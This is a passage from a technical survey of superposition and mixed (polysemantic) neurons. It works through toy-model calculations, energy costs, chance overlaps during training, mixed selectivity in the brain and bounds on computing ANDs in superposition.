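This third calculation compares the two codes with an energy cost. For equally important sources, sharing lowers the error from p/3 − p²/4 to p²/3, and it raises the energy by 1 + p/3 − p²/2. Sharing has the lower total cost if α, the price of a unit of energy, is below

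$$\frac{p/3 - 7p^2/12}{1 + p/3 - p^2/2} .$$

| p | Error saved by sharing | Extra energy | Sharing wins when α is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.021 | 1.04 | 0.020 |
| 0.3 | 0.048 | 1.06 | 0.045 |
| 0.1 | 0.028 | 1.03 | 0.027 |
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 1.00 | 0.0033 |
| 0.001 | 0.00033 | 1.00 | 0.00033 |

The extra energy barely changes with p because the neuron is active on every input, including those with neither source. The benefit falls in proportion to p because dropping a rare source causes little error. In the original toy model, greater sparsity always favours this kind of sharing, but an energy cost reverses this when sources are very sparse. At α = 0.02, opposites do best only for p between 0.07 and 0.5, and if α is above about 0.045 they never do best.

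A neuron that follows one source does not have this problem. It adds an energy penalty of αp/3 and removes an error of about p/3, so it is worth having at any sparsity if α is well below 1.

The same reasoning explains the result in *Convex Efficient Coding* that OFF neurons do not encode sparse variables. The neuron above acts as an OFF neuron for the second source, which takes a lot of energy when that source is usually absent.

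The threshold assumes that the neuron covers the second source's whole range. A network could instead use a smaller baseline b and let the activity stop at zero when $x_2$ is larger than b. When b is small, the reduction in error is roughly proportional to b, while the baseline's energy is proportional to b², so a small amount of sharing is still worthwhile. At p = 0.01 and α = 0.1, the best baseline is about 0.04. The neuron then distinguishes values of the second source only up to 0.04 and encodes anything larger as 0.04. As sparsity increases, the range the neuron encodes for the second source shrinks gradually instead of dropping to zero at a threshold.

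### Ten sources in five neurons

Five neurons can form exactly ten different pairs. The fourth calculation gives each of ten on-off sources its own pair, and an active source adds 1 to the activity of both its neurons. No neuron needs a baseline, and when no source is active the whole layer is silent. If a source uses neurons a and b, its readout is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(h_a + h_b - 1) .$$

When only one source is active, its readout is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The readout for a source that shares one of its two neurons is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. For a source that shares neither, the sum is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, which the ReLU turns into 0, so all ten readouts are correct.

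Two active sources cause false detections. Suppose one source uses neurons 1 and 2 and the other uses 3 and 4. All four neurons have the value 1, so the readouts for the pairs 1-3, 1-4, 2-3 and 2-4 also indicate a source. If the active pairs are 1-2 and 1-3, neuron 1 has the value 2. The readouts for both active sources are then 2, and the pairs 1-4, 1-5 and 2-3 give false detections.

How much simultaneous activity matters depends on how often two or more sources are active on the same input. If the sources are independent, this happens on 0.4% of inputs at p = 0.01 and on 26% at p = 0.1.

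A better readout can prevent the false detections without changing the code. It adds the source's own two neurons, subtracts the other three and halves the result:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{h_a + h_b - h_c - h_d - h_e}{2}\Big) .$$

A source that shares one neuron with the pair a-b now contributes +1 and −1, which cancel. Only the three sources that share neither neuron affect the reading, and they lower it. This readout never reports an absent source, and it misses an active source only when one of those three is also active. It also works for graded sources, because a lone source with the value x reads as x.

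The network could instead encode ten on-off sources as five pairs of opposites, with each pair sharing a neuron that has a baseline of 1. It could also keep five sources and drop the other five. The table compares the total squared error and activity energy of these codes, using the best constant as the output for dropped sources.

| Code | Error at p = 0.01 | Energy at p = 0.01 | Error at p = 0.1 | Energy at p = 0.1 |
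|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep five sources, one per neuron | 0.050 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| Pairs of neurons, with a cut-off at 1 | 0.021 | 0.21 | 2.42 | 2.6 |
| Pairs of neurons, subtracting the others | 0.003 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 2.6 |
| Opposites on a baseline | 0.001 | 5.10 | 0.10 | 5.9 |

Opposites have the smallest error in both cases because they fail only when two particular sources occur together. But at p = 0.01 they use about 25 times as much energy as the pair code, almost all of it on baselines. Each neuron in the pair code carries four sources, so overlap adds only 3p, or 3%, to the code's energy at this sparsity. Most of the pair code's extra energy over single-source coding comes from representing twice as many sources with two neurons each.

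Adding α times the energy to the error shows which code is best at each price, with the subtracting readout for the pairs.

| p | Opposites are best when α is | Pairs are best when α is | Single-source coding is best when α is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | below 0.052 | 0.052 to 0.085 | above 0.085 |
| 0.01 | below 0.0004 | 0.0004 to 0.30 | above 0.30 |
| 0.001 | below 0.000004 | 0.000004 to 0.33 | above 0.33 |

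(When α exceeds 1 − p, it is cheaper still for the layer to stay silent.)

As sources become rarer, opposites soon use too much energy, and pairs become the best code for most values of α, because the benefit of the pair code and its energy both shrink in proportion to p. In the limit, pairs let the network keep five more sources, which reduces error by 5p and adds 15p of energy, so pairs do better than dropping those sources whenever α is below 1/3. For most values of α, the energy penalty changes how very sparse sources share neurons, from opposites that are always active to overlapping groups that are usually silent. The penalty does not by itself push a network with too few neurons back to single-source neurons.

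The exact ranges depend on the assumption that an active source adds 1 to each of its neurons. A network that is also penalized for readout weights could use weaker activity and larger weights. Both forms of sharing would then require lower energy penalties as p falls, but opposites would still lose to pairs first. The comparison covers only a few codes, and a combination of single-source and shared neurons might do better than any of them, particularly when sources differ in importance.

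*Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) describes superposition in similar terms, but with overlapping sets of neurons, one set per source, instead of nearly orthogonal directions. One practical advantage is that researchers can look for these sets in the weights without recording any activity.

### Pairs of neurons in a trained network

Elhage and colleagues found pairs like these by training a network, although they did not penalise activity. They added a ReLU to the hidden layer of their storage model:

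$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx), \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b) .$$

The network had ten sources and five neurons, and each source was 0.75 times as important as the one before. Such small networks were hard to optimise, so the researchers trained 1,000 at each level of sparsity and examined the one with the lowest loss.

| p | How the five neurons represent the sources |
|---|---|
| 0.5 and above | Each neuron carries one source |
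| 0.2 to 0.5 | Three neurons carry one source each, and two neurons share three more |
| 0.15 | Two neurons carry one source each, and three neurons share five more |
| 0.12 | One neuron carries one source, and four neurons share six more |
| 0.05 to 0.08 | All five neurons share eight sources |
| 0.04 and below | Each source has a pair of neurons |

The number of represented sources rises from five to ten as the sources become sparser, and the most important ones keep their own neurons longest. At p = 0.12 the shared neurons follow an unusual pattern. One separates more important sources from less important ones. Each more important source then uses two of the other three neurons, and each less important source uses a single neuron.

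The experiment differs less from the calculation than its missing energy cost suggests. Its hidden layer had no bias, so a neuron could not have a fixed baseline, and a lone source with a negative weight could not lower an activity that was already zero. One neuron therefore could not represent two sources by changing its activity in opposite directions. A high energy cost rules out the same arrangement because maintaining the baseline would take too much energy. In both cases, the network has to represent sparse sources by activating neurons that are otherwise silent.

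The networks could also do this with the same weights for encoding and reading. If each source has a weight of $1/\sqrt{2}$ on its own two neurons and $-1/\sqrt{2}$ on the other three, the ReLU silences those three when the source is active alone. The network then reads that source exactly and reads zero for every other source, without any output bias. Elhage and colleagues do not report that their networks used these weights.

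The calculated and trained results agree only roughly on how sparse the sources must be to favor pairs. For equally important on-off sources and no energy cost, pairs have a lower error than dropping five sources when p is below about 0.02 with the cut-off readout, or below about 0.165 with the subtracting one. The trained networks settled on pairs at p = 0.04 and below. Their sources had graded values and unequal importance, and the networks could also use codes between the two extremes, as they did over most of the range.

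Elhage and colleagues also describe a weakness of the experiment that makes the energy cost more relevant. When they gave the hidden layer a bias, training made all the biases positive, which kept the neurons in the range where a ReLU is linear and so no longer restricts the code. Even without a bias, a network with enough sources could produce nearly the same effect, because many weak contributions add up to a fairly steady background. They conclude that such a network uses the ReLU's nonlinearity only when it can't avoid it.

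In the terms of the third calculation, these networks used baselines that carried no penalty. A penalty on activity would discourage both ways of producing a baseline. It penalizes a bias directly, and it penalizes a steady background because the energy includes the square of a neuron's average activity. If the hidden layer has a bias and the sources are sparse, a small penalty on squared activity should therefore change the best code from directions unrelated to individual neurons to overlapping groups of neurons. Nobody appears to have tested this prediction.

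### Rare combinations

The pair code works by giving up accuracy on inputs with several active sources. The theorem of Dorrell and colleagues requires exact recovery of those inputs, however rare they are. With enough neurons, it therefore predicts single-source neurons for independent sources, whether p = 0.001 or p = 0.5.

In an appendix, they show what happens when a network is allowed to make errors instead. Their dataset has two sources and four points, one at each corner of a square. One corner has a probability of 0.01 and the other three have 0.33 each. With a high enough penalty on errors, the network reproduced all four points and each neuron followed one source. With a lower penalty, it made some errors and its neurons responded to a mix of the two sources.

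The network's trade-off is similar to the one in the calculations above. An error on the rare corner affects one input in a hundred, while keeping the sources separate uses energy on all of them. Once the corner matters little, the remaining three points are no longer range-independent, and a mixed neuron can use less energy. Two independent on-off sources are also active together on 1% of inputs when p = 0.1, but their other three combinations are not equally common, so the example does not give a threshold for sparse sources. It does show that, in the energy account, a one-in-a-hundred combination matters less than a common one once errors have a finite penalty.

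In the imperfect-recovery theorem in *Convex Efficient Coding*, as with exact recovery, the best code is single-source if the convex hull of the data contains a certain ellipse. The shape of the ellipse now depends on how heavily activity and weights are penalised relative to errors. In the paper's example with two sources, weak penalties lead to single-source neurons and stronger penalties lead to mixed ones.

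Neither example involves a shortage of neurons. The theorem requires more neurons than sources, and the corner example has only two sources. A network can therefore give up accuracy and use mixed neurons to save energy even when it has a neuron available for every source.

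## Do mixed neurons show that a network is short of neurons?

A shortage of neurons forces a layer to mix sources or leave some out, but mixing does not prove a shortage. A layer with plenty of neurons may also mix sources because the data lack some extreme combinations or because the network tolerates errors, as the energy account predicts. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) lists two other explanations. Source directions may not line up with neurons, or training noise, such as randomly switching neurons off, may lead the network to spread each source over several neurons. Mixing can also come from chance, from what later layers compute, or from an analysis that overlooks a source.

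### Chance overlaps at the start of training

Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2023), in *Incidental polysemanticity*, study a network much like the toy model of Elhage and colleagues. It has k sources, at least as many neurons, and the output $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x)$ without biases. Each training input has exactly one active source, with the value 1, and training penalises the sum of the neurons' absolute activities. The loss is

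$$\sum_i \Big[(1 - \lVert w_i\rVert^2)^2 + \sum_{j \neq i} \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot w_j)^2 + \lambda \lVert w_i\rVert_1\Big],$$

where $\lVert w_i\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights of source i and λ sets the size of the penalty.

The random starting weights spread every source over all the neurons. Reducing the reconstruction error makes each weight grow in proportion to its size, while the penalty shrinks all weights at the same constant rate. Large weights therefore grow and small ones fall to zero. The threshold between growing and shrinking stays close to the typical size of the surviving weights, so it rises as fewer survive. Each source ends up with one neuron, usually the one on which its starting weight was largest.

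Two sources have their largest starting weight on the same neuron with probability 1/n. If the two weights have the same sign, each source causes an error in the other's output. Training then shrinks both weights until at least one source loses the neuron. If the signs are opposite, the interference is negative, the ReLU removes it, and both sources stay. Half of all collisions are of this kind, so the expected number of mixed neurons is about

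$$\frac{k(k-1)}{2} \cdot \frac{1}{n} \cdot \frac{1}{2} \approx \frac{k^2}{4n}.$$

Lecomte and colleagues trained networks with 256 sources and between 256 and 4,096 neurons. The formula gives 64 mixed neurons for the smallest network and 4 for the largest. In the trained networks, the number of mixed neurons fell in proportion to 1/n, and the factor of 1/4 was fairly accurate. With 256 sources, the expected number drops below one only when the layer has more than about 16,000 neurons.

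The mixed code has no advantage here. Each source has one weight of about the same size whether or not it shares its neuron, so the penalty is the same for both codes, and neither produces interference. Only the starting weights determine which code the network learns.

The result depends on activity being able to go negative. The category theorem of Whittington and colleagues shows that the lowest-energy code has no shared neurons when activity is nonnegative and the readout is linear.

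Another objection, from a commenter on the report, is that the training data never contain two sources at once. The commenter expects mixing to fall, probably to zero, if sources occur together often enough and training lasts long enough. The reply was that this does need testing, but that most unrelated sources rarely occur together in practice.

A short calculation suggests that shared neurons could persist anyway. Suppose two sources already share a neuron as opposites, and one of them gains a small weight ε on an empty neuron. The reconstruction changes only in proportion to ε², but the penalty rises in proportion to ε. The first step towards separation therefore raises the loss, however often the two sources occur together. The calculation applies to pairs that have already formed, but frequent co-occurrence might still prevent them from forming earlier in training.

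The penalty on absolute activity is uncommon in practice, but Lecomte and colleagues report in their workshop paper *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that noise in the neurons can also produce chance mixing. Starting conditions matter in other toy networks too. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022), networks that started with negative biases ended up with about as little mixing as the best network trained with an activity penalty.

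### Mixing that helps a linear readout

Some computations need neurons that respond to combinations of sources. Miller and Fusi (2013) give the example of a task with two pictures in sequence. The first is A or B, the second is A′ or B′, and a readout neuron should respond only to the matching pairs, A with A′ and B with B′.

Let a be 1 for A and 0 for B, and let b be 1 for A′ and 0 for B′. With one neuron for each variable, the readout can only compute a weighted sum $\alpha a + \beta b + \gamma$. Over the two matching pairs these sums add up to $\alpha + \beta + 2\gamma$, and over the two mismatched pairs they add up to the same total. No threshold can therefore have both matches above it and both mismatches below it. A third neuron with activity ab, which responds only to A followed by A′, solves the problem, because

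$$1 - a - b + 2ab$$

is 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch.

The third neuron has to respond nonlinearly, because a neuron with activity a + b would add nothing that the readout could not already compute. Neuroscientists call a nonlinear response to a combination of sources nonlinear mixed selectivity.

The advantage grows quickly with the number of sources. Two on-off sources allow 16 different yes-or-no rules, and a linear readout from single-source neurons can implement 14 of them. For three sources it can implement 104 of 256, and for four only 1,882 of 65,536. With enough nonlinearly mixed neurons, a linear readout can implement every rule, but for four sources that takes at least 15 neurons. This kind of mixing is therefore associated with having more neurons than sources. Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016) similarly report that specialised neurons produce activity with few dimensions,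 while nonlinear mixing produces activity with many.

*The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (Rigotti, Barak and colleagues, 2013) tested this on prefrontal neurons in monkeys performing a memory task. According to Shi and colleagues' summary, the estimated number of dimensions reached the maximum that the task conditions allowed. It fell short of that maximum in a simulated population of single-source neurons with the same noise. The estimate is partly an extrapolation, because the researchers had to enlarge the recorded population by resampling. In *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons*, neurons that nonlinearly combined memory with vision carried the matching information that animals needed to find a reward.

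Artificial networks have similar reasons to mix. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of multiplying two numbers, x and y, with a layer of ReLU neurons. A natural solution uses

$$xy = \frac{(x+y)^2}{4} - \frac{(x-y)^2}{4}$$

and approximates each square with several ReLU neurons. These neurons respond to both x and y, although there are only two sources and many neurons.

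Whether such neurons count as mixed depends partly on the choice of sources. Someone who treats x + y and x − y as the sources would find one source per neuron. The same is true of the neuron that responds to A followed by A′, if the combination is useful enough that a large network would have a neuron for it.

### Mixing that protects against noise

Neurons that respond to combinations can make a code more reliable even when the readout does not need combinations. Johnston, Palmer and Freedman (2020), in *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation*, give the example of objects that are square or triangular and red or blue. A single-source code uses four neurons, one for each shape and one for each colour, and a mixed code also uses four, one for each combination, such as red squares.

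In the single-source code, every object activates two neurons, so its energy is 2 if each active neuron has the value 1. A red square and a blue square differ in two neurons, so the squared distance between their activity patterns is 2. In the mixed code, each object activates one neuron, so its energy is 1, but the squared distance between any two objects is still 2. Multiplying the mixed code's activity by √2 raises its energy to 2, the same as in the single-source code, and its squared distances to 4. The red and blue squares are then further apart than in the single-source code, so noise is less likely to make one look like the other.

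If there are m sources and each neuron responds to one combination of values for r of them, the squared distance between the two closest patterns, divided by the energy, is 2r/m. This ratio increases with each additional source that the neurons combine.

With five sources that each take five values, a single-source code needs 25 neurons, while a code that combines four sources per neuron needs 3,125. When the size of the signal (the square root of its energy) is nine times the noise in each neuron, Johnston and colleagues' approximation gives an error on about 4% of inputs for the single-source code and about one in eight million for the four-source code. Their simulations agreed closely with the approximation when the signal was strong.

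That many neurons also use energy when they are silent. Johnston and colleagues included this energy use and found that mixing still gave the most widely separated patterns when the total energy was large enough. Single-source codes can do better when energy is scarce and large errors matter more than small ones. If every combination has its own neuron, an error is as likely to give a stimulus very different from the true one as a similar one.

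This does not contradict the energy theorems, although both approaches penalise squared activity. The main energy theorems concern neurons that respond linearly to each source, whereas Johnston and colleagues allow nonlinear responses, add noise, and use a decoder that picks the most likely stimulus. If the combinations count as categories, a code with a neuron for every combination also gives each category its own neuron, which is the arrangement the category theorem favours.

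Johnston and colleagues also reanalysed recordings from the lateral intraparietal area of monkeys that were sorting moving patterns into categories. The neurons mixed two variables that were unrelated in the task, so no useful linear readout depended on the mixture. This makes computation an unlikely reason for the mixing. The result fits the noise explanation, but it also fits mixing by chance, which would be useless for the task too.

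### Symmetric mixtures

A small network trained on modular addition (adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number) mixed its sources for yet another reason. It represented numbers as waves of two frequencies. It had enough dimensions to keep the frequencies apart, but each of the four columns of its embedding matrix combined both. Multiplying the embedding by a suitable matrix separated them, and a matching change in the next layer kept the network's output the same. The next layer's weights had all been close to 1 or −1, but after the change many were close to zero.

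The proposed explanation of these "symmetric mixtures" is that they make outputs larger. A network trained with cross-entropy can keep lowering its loss by scaling up its outputs, even after it gets the answers right. Suppose no weight may exceed 1. If two sources are copied to separate dimensions and read back, they keep their original size. With the mixture $(s_1 + s_2,\; s_1 - s_2)$, adding the two activities gives $2s_1$ and subtracting them gives $2s_2$, so the outputs are twice as large. With four sources in four dimensions, a similar mixture makes the outputs four times as large.

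Ordinary weight decay would not favour the mixture, although it is given as one reason why the weights stay small. Weight decay penalises the sum of squared weights, and a separate code with weights of √2 produces the same doubled outputs as the mixture with the same sum. Something would have to limit each weight individually, and the experiment does not identify what.

Here, too, the source directions remain at right angles, as in the code rotated by 45 degrees, and the embedding has no privileged basis.

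### A source missing from the analysis

Sometimes the neurons are not mixed at all. Dorrell and colleagues simulated an animal moving around rooms that each contained three objects. They trained a linear recurrent network, with the usual energy penalties and nonnegative activity, to report the displacement to each object. In half of the rooms the objects were placed randomly, and in the other half they were clustered along a randomly placed line. Their positions were therefore correlated, but every combination of extreme positions could occur.

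Each neuron encoded one object, as the range condition predicts. Dorrell and colleagues then pretended to know about only two of the objects and analysed the same neurons again. In this analysis, the neurons that encoded the third object appeared to respond to both of the others.

We can calculate the size of this effect in a simple case. Suppose a neuron follows only the tree, and the dog, the car and the tree have equal variance and pairwise correlations of 0.5. Someone who doesn't know about the tree and fits the neuron's activity with a weighted sum of the dog and the car will find a weight of 1/3 on each. The fit explains a third of the neuron's variance. Neurons that follow only the dog or only the car still appear to follow one source, so the layer appears to contain both single-source and mixed neurons.

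Dorrell and colleagues suggest that this may explain some reports of entorhinal neurons that respond to position, direction and speed, although they think many of those neurons really are mixed. The missing source may also be a concept the researcher does not know. A comment on *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of a direction that tracks entropy. Someone who had never studied thermodynamics would see it respond to both heat and the mixing of gases, and conclude that it was polysemantic. In a language model, the overlooked source can be a word form that several meanings share, according to *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026).

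### Telling the causes apart

Shi and colleagues report that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes to mixing in a trained model. However, the causes should produce different results in some fairly simple tests.

| Cause of mixing | Effect of widening the layer | Retraining from other random starts | Directions of the sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few neurons | Mixing can end once every source has a neuron | Which sources share varies, unless the data favour certain groups | Linearly dependent |
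| Chance overlap | The number of mixed neurons falls as 1/n | Different pairs share each time | Linearly dependent where two sources share a neuron |
| Useful combinations or noise protection | Mixing continues or increases | Similar combinations recur | Can be independent |
| Rotation, including symmetric mixtures | Mixing can continue | The mixtures can differ | At right angles |
| Source missing from the analysis | Apparent mixing continues | The same sources appear mixed | Independent once the missing source is included |

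Widening the network works best as a test when the number of sources is known. With 256 sources, there is no shortage once the network has 256 neurons, but chance alone would still leave about 16 mixed neurons out of 1,024. In a real model, extra neurons may let the network represent sources it had dropped, as in the large toy models of Guo and colleagues, so mixing that persists after widening does not rule out a shortage. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment that split neurons into a larger number with fewer connections each, keeping the total number of nonzero weights fixed. Mixing fell and accuracy on logic tasks rose, most of all where neurons had carried the most sources. We would expect this result if neurons had been in short supply, but having fewer connections also limits what each neuron can mix.

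Changing sparsity does not clearly show whether a network is short of neurons. Rarer sources share neurons more in the toy models, but rarity also weakens any pressure to separate sources that came to share a neuron by chance, so sharing could increase with or without a shortage. A more specific test takes two sources that share a neuron, makes them occur together more often, and retrains the network from the start. A layer with spare neurons can separate the two without affecting other sources, while a layer short of neurons has to move the interference to other sources or stop representing one.

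Training the network repeatedly can show whether the data determine which sources share a neuron. In the chance model, a particular pair shares a neuron in about one in 2n runs, or one in 512 with 256 neurons. A pair that shares much more often than that probably does so because of the data or the task. But if different pairs share in each run, the cause could be either chance or a shortage of neurons, because a network with too few neurons also has many equally good ways to group similar sources.

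Two sources that share a neuron with weights of 1 and −1 have linearly dependent directions, so the test of Elhage and colleagues would count them as superposed even in a layer with hundreds of unused neurons. Counting the dimensions that all the directions span can rule out a shortage. With 256 sources, 1,024 neurons and 16 pairs that share a neuron by chance, the directions span 240 dimensions and leave 784 unused, so a shortage cannot explain the sharing. If the directions span all n dimensions of a layer and a readout can recover more than n sources, the layer holds more sources than it has dimensions.

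This comparison requires a complete list of sources, which nobody has for a large model. Lecomte and colleagues leave open whether the final weights are enough to distinguish chance mixing from necessary mixing, but they propose an experiment that needs no list. They suggest copying a mixed neuron, halving the outgoing weights of both copies, adding a little noise to their incoming weights, and training for a few more steps. If the sources shared the neuron by chance, they may move to different copies. In the toy model, each source should settle on whichever copy the noise favours, so a pair would separate about half the time. If the neuron's response to a combination of sources is useful, both copies should still respond to that combination. Sources could also separate because a crowded layer uses the extra neuron, so the experiment is better at identifying useful combinations than at distinguishing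 chance mixing from a shortage of neurons.

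## Does computing with sources need more neurons than storing them?

In the energy theorems and the storage model, the hidden layer only has to pass on its sources. A layer in a working network also calculates new sources from old ones. For example, it may need to detect that a dog and a car appear in the same image, which no weighted sum of the two sources can do exactly. Such calculations need nonlinear neurons, and errors in the calculations become part of the next layer's input. Storage limits therefore don't determine how many neurons a network needs.

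### Absolute values in shared neurons

Elhage and colleagues trained a network to output the absolute value of each source, with active sources drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. Two ReLU neurons can do this for one source, because $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. With three sources and six neurons, training produced this solution.

They then gave a network 100 sources and 40 neurons, enough for 20 sources if no neuron was shared. Each source was 0.8 times as important as the one before. When p was 0.3 or more, every neuron carried one source. At p = 0.1, a few neurons were slightly mixed. At p = 0.03, a small number of neurons carried many of the less important sources. At p = 0.001, all 40 were highly mixed.

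Suppose one neuron handles positive values of $x_1$ and negative values of $x_2$:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(w x_1 - x_2/w),$$

and the two outputs read it with weights 1/w and w. If only $x_1$ is active, with the value 1, the first output correctly receives 1, but the second receives w² instead of 0. If only $x_2$ is active, with the value −1, the second output correctly receives 1 and the first wrongly receives 1/w². The two errors always multiply to 1, so changing w only moves interference from one source to the other.

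Elhage and colleagues found neurons with lopsided weights, such as 2 and −1/2, which make the errors 4 and 1/4. Another neuron then strongly inhibits the second output when $x_1$ is positive, and the output's ReLU sets the negative result to zero. This saves a neuron only if the inhibiting neuron also computes something else.

### Twenty-eight ANDs from fourteen neurons

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies a task with many more outputs than inputs. Given k on-off sources, a layer must compute the AND of every pair, which is 1 if both sources are active and 0 otherwise. The layer can do this by giving each pair of sources $x_i$ and $x_j$ its own neuron with activity $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i + x_j - 1)$, but this takes k(k − 1)/2 neurons.

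The construction connects each neuron to a random set of sources with weight 1 and gives it a bias of −1, so that it responds when at least two of its sources are active. The readout for a pair of sources averages the neurons connected to both. Other active sources can also activate some of these neurons, but the average stays close to the right answer if few sources are active.

A regular arrangement shows how this works with small numbers. Label the corners of a cube with eight sources, and connect one neuron to each of these groups of four corners:

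- the six faces
- the six rectangles that join opposite edges
- the two tetrahedra formed by alternate corners

This gives 14 neurons for 28 pairs. Every pair of corners belongs to exactly three groups, and every set of three corners belongs to exactly one. Averaging a pair's three neurons gives the following readings.

| Active sources | Pair with both active | Pair with one active | Pair with neither active |
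|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1/3 | 0 or 1/3 |
| 3 | 4/3 | 2/3 | 0 or 1/3 |
| 4 | 5/3 | 1 | 1/3 or 2/3 |

With at most three active sources, a cut-off between 2/3 and 1 gives the right answer for all 28 ANDs. With four active sources, the readout for a pair with one active member is 1. This is the same as the readout for a pair with both members active when no other sources are active, so no fixed cut-off can distinguish the two cases.

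The arrangement saves neurons only if the next layer can work with the approximate readings, because applying a cut-off to every reading would take 28 more neurons.

Hänni and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of active sources and an error of at most ε, a layer needs no more than about $(\log k)^8/\varepsilon^2$ neurons when each source arrives on its own input. This bound grows far more slowly than the number of pairs, but Shi and colleagues calculate that $(\log_2 k)^8$ is already about 25 billion for a million sources. If the sources arrive in superposition, the number of neurons grows roughly as $\sqrt{k}$, because the layer must also handle interference in its input.

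The main limit here is the number of neurons that compute, rather than the number of dimensions that store the sources. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives every AND its own threshold neuron, which reads directly from the shared stored code. For a million sources with ten active, its formulas give a necessary number of stored dimensions of roughly 1,400 to 2,600, depending on the neurons' bias and on how the test counts errors. Vompa's formula for storage alone gives about 1,500, for errors below 1/2 and a 1% chance of failure. But computing the AND of every pair this way takes about 500 billion threshold neurons.

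### How many neurons are necessary

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) derives a lower bound by counting the functions a network might have to compute. The simplest case is a permutation, which only changes the order of the sources. Since $k$ sources have $k!$ possible orders, an architecture that can produce any of them, depending on its weights, needs at least $\log_2 k!$ bits of weights, or about $k \log_2 k$ bits for large $k$.

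For a million sources, that is 18.5 million bits. At eight bits per weight, a single square weight matrix needs at least 1,520 neurons, one for each row and column. The table compares this minimum with the number of neurons that is enough for storage by Vompa's formula, with two active sources and the same error limits as before.

| Sources | Neurons that are enough to store them | Neurons necessary to reorder them in any way |
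|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 306 | 1,520 |
| 1 billion | 416 | 59,600 |

Reordering involves no difficult calculation, so this requirement comes entirely from specifying which source goes where. By the same argument, computing an ordered list of N chosen ANDs takes on the order of N log N bits of weights, or $\sqrt{N \log N}$ neurons if the network has a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits per weight. The bound still holds if the network is allowed to be wrong on a fixed share of inputs, below one half.

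Adler and Shavit also construct networks that come close to it. When no more than two sources are active, about $\sqrt{N} \log N$ neurons can compute any such list exactly, with inputs and outputs both in superposition. For an AND whose inputs occur in few other ANDs, the construction picks a random set of neurons and routes both inputs to it. With a bias of −1, these neurons respond only when both inputs are active, apart from noise where sets overlap. The network averages over each set, writes the answers into a new shared code and removes the remaining noise with further ReLUs. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* found similar sets in small networks that learned pairwise ANDs through ordinary training.

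More active sources make the construction much larger. With $a$ active sources, it grows by a factor of about $a\,2^a \log k$. For ten active sources, $a\,2^a$ alone is 10,240.

The all-pairs construction of Hänni and colleagues uses fewer neurons than this lower bound seems to permit, but Shi and colleagues explain why the results do not conflict. The construction always computes the AND of every pair, so its weights do not have to specify which functions to compute. The readout also has separate weights for each AND, and the neuron count does not include those weights.

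For tasks that do require a choice, n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n functions. They can store exponentially many sources, but only if the number active at once stays fixed. If each source has a fixed probability p of being active, storage can be the tighter limit. With 10,000 neurons and p = 0.001, the storage estimate for the toy model is about 1.5 million sources, while n²/ln n is about 11 million. Both figures ignore constants, so the comparison is rough.

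### Errors over several layers

Errors that do little harm in one layer can make neurons in the next layer respond wrongly. In the cube example with two active sources, the reading is 1 for the true pair and 1/3 for 15 of the 27 other pairs. Suppose a neuron in the next layer has to detect when two particular ANDs are both true. If one is true and the other is false but has a reading of 1/3, the neuron's activity is 1 + 1/3 − 1 = 1/3 instead of 0. A cleaning neuron with activity $\mathrm{ReLU}(3r/2 - 1/2)$ would turn a reading r of 1/3 into 0 and leave 1 unchanged, but the network would need one for every AND.

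To reduce interference between sources, Hänni and colleagues add error-correction layers whose neurons also serve many sources. Each layer outputs the same sources in a shared code with less interference. Alternating these layers with computing layers lets a network of n neurons per layer imitate a sparse logical circuit with about $n^{3/2}$ sources per layer, for almost all admissible inputs. For a million sources, this means about 10,000 neurons per layer, compared with about 1,000 for a single layer without correction. These figures ignore logarithmic factors and the number of active sources. The network also has twice as many layers as the circuit.

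A layer may be unable to compute with sources even when a cut-off can recover each one. Suppose each of two sources counts as present when its continuous value is above zero, however slightly. A cut-off recovers each source perfectly, but Hänni and colleagues prove that no single ReLU layer, however wide, makes the AND of the two sources readable with a linear cut-off. The answer would have to change abruptly between almost identical inputs, which is impossible for a layer with finite weights.

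### The dispute over compressed computation

These constructions show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. In 2025, Braun and colleagues presented a network that seemed to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons. Its 100 sources were sparse and took values between −1 and 1. A network that computed 50 of the functions perfectly and ignored the rest would have an average squared error of 1/12 (about 0.083) per active source. The trained network had an error of about 0.06, and it treated all 100 sources alike.

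Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced this advantage to the way the network handled its inputs. It placed the sources in random, nearly orthogonal directions and carried them to the output through a connection that bypassed the neurons. Because the directions overlapped slightly, each source leaked into the outputs of others. For the neurons, this was the same as learning

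$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + Mx,$$

where the matrix M describes the mixing that they had to correct.

When Bhagat and colleagues set the mixing matrix M to zero, the advantage disappeared for sparse sources. The error of a network trained with mixing returned to that of the simple solution as soon as they continued training it without mixing. Random mixing matrices produced a similar advantage, which grew with the strength of the mixing up to a point. The neurons' weights lay mostly in the 50 strongest directions of M. Weights derived from M alone also beat the simple solution, but by less than trained weights did, so part of the mechanism remains unexplained.

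A short calculation shows that no network of this kind could have reached 0.06 without the mixing. Its linear readout spans at most 50 dimensions, while the 100 targets vary independently. The lowest possible squared error is then

$$\frac{1}{12}\left(1 - \frac{3p}{8}\right)$$

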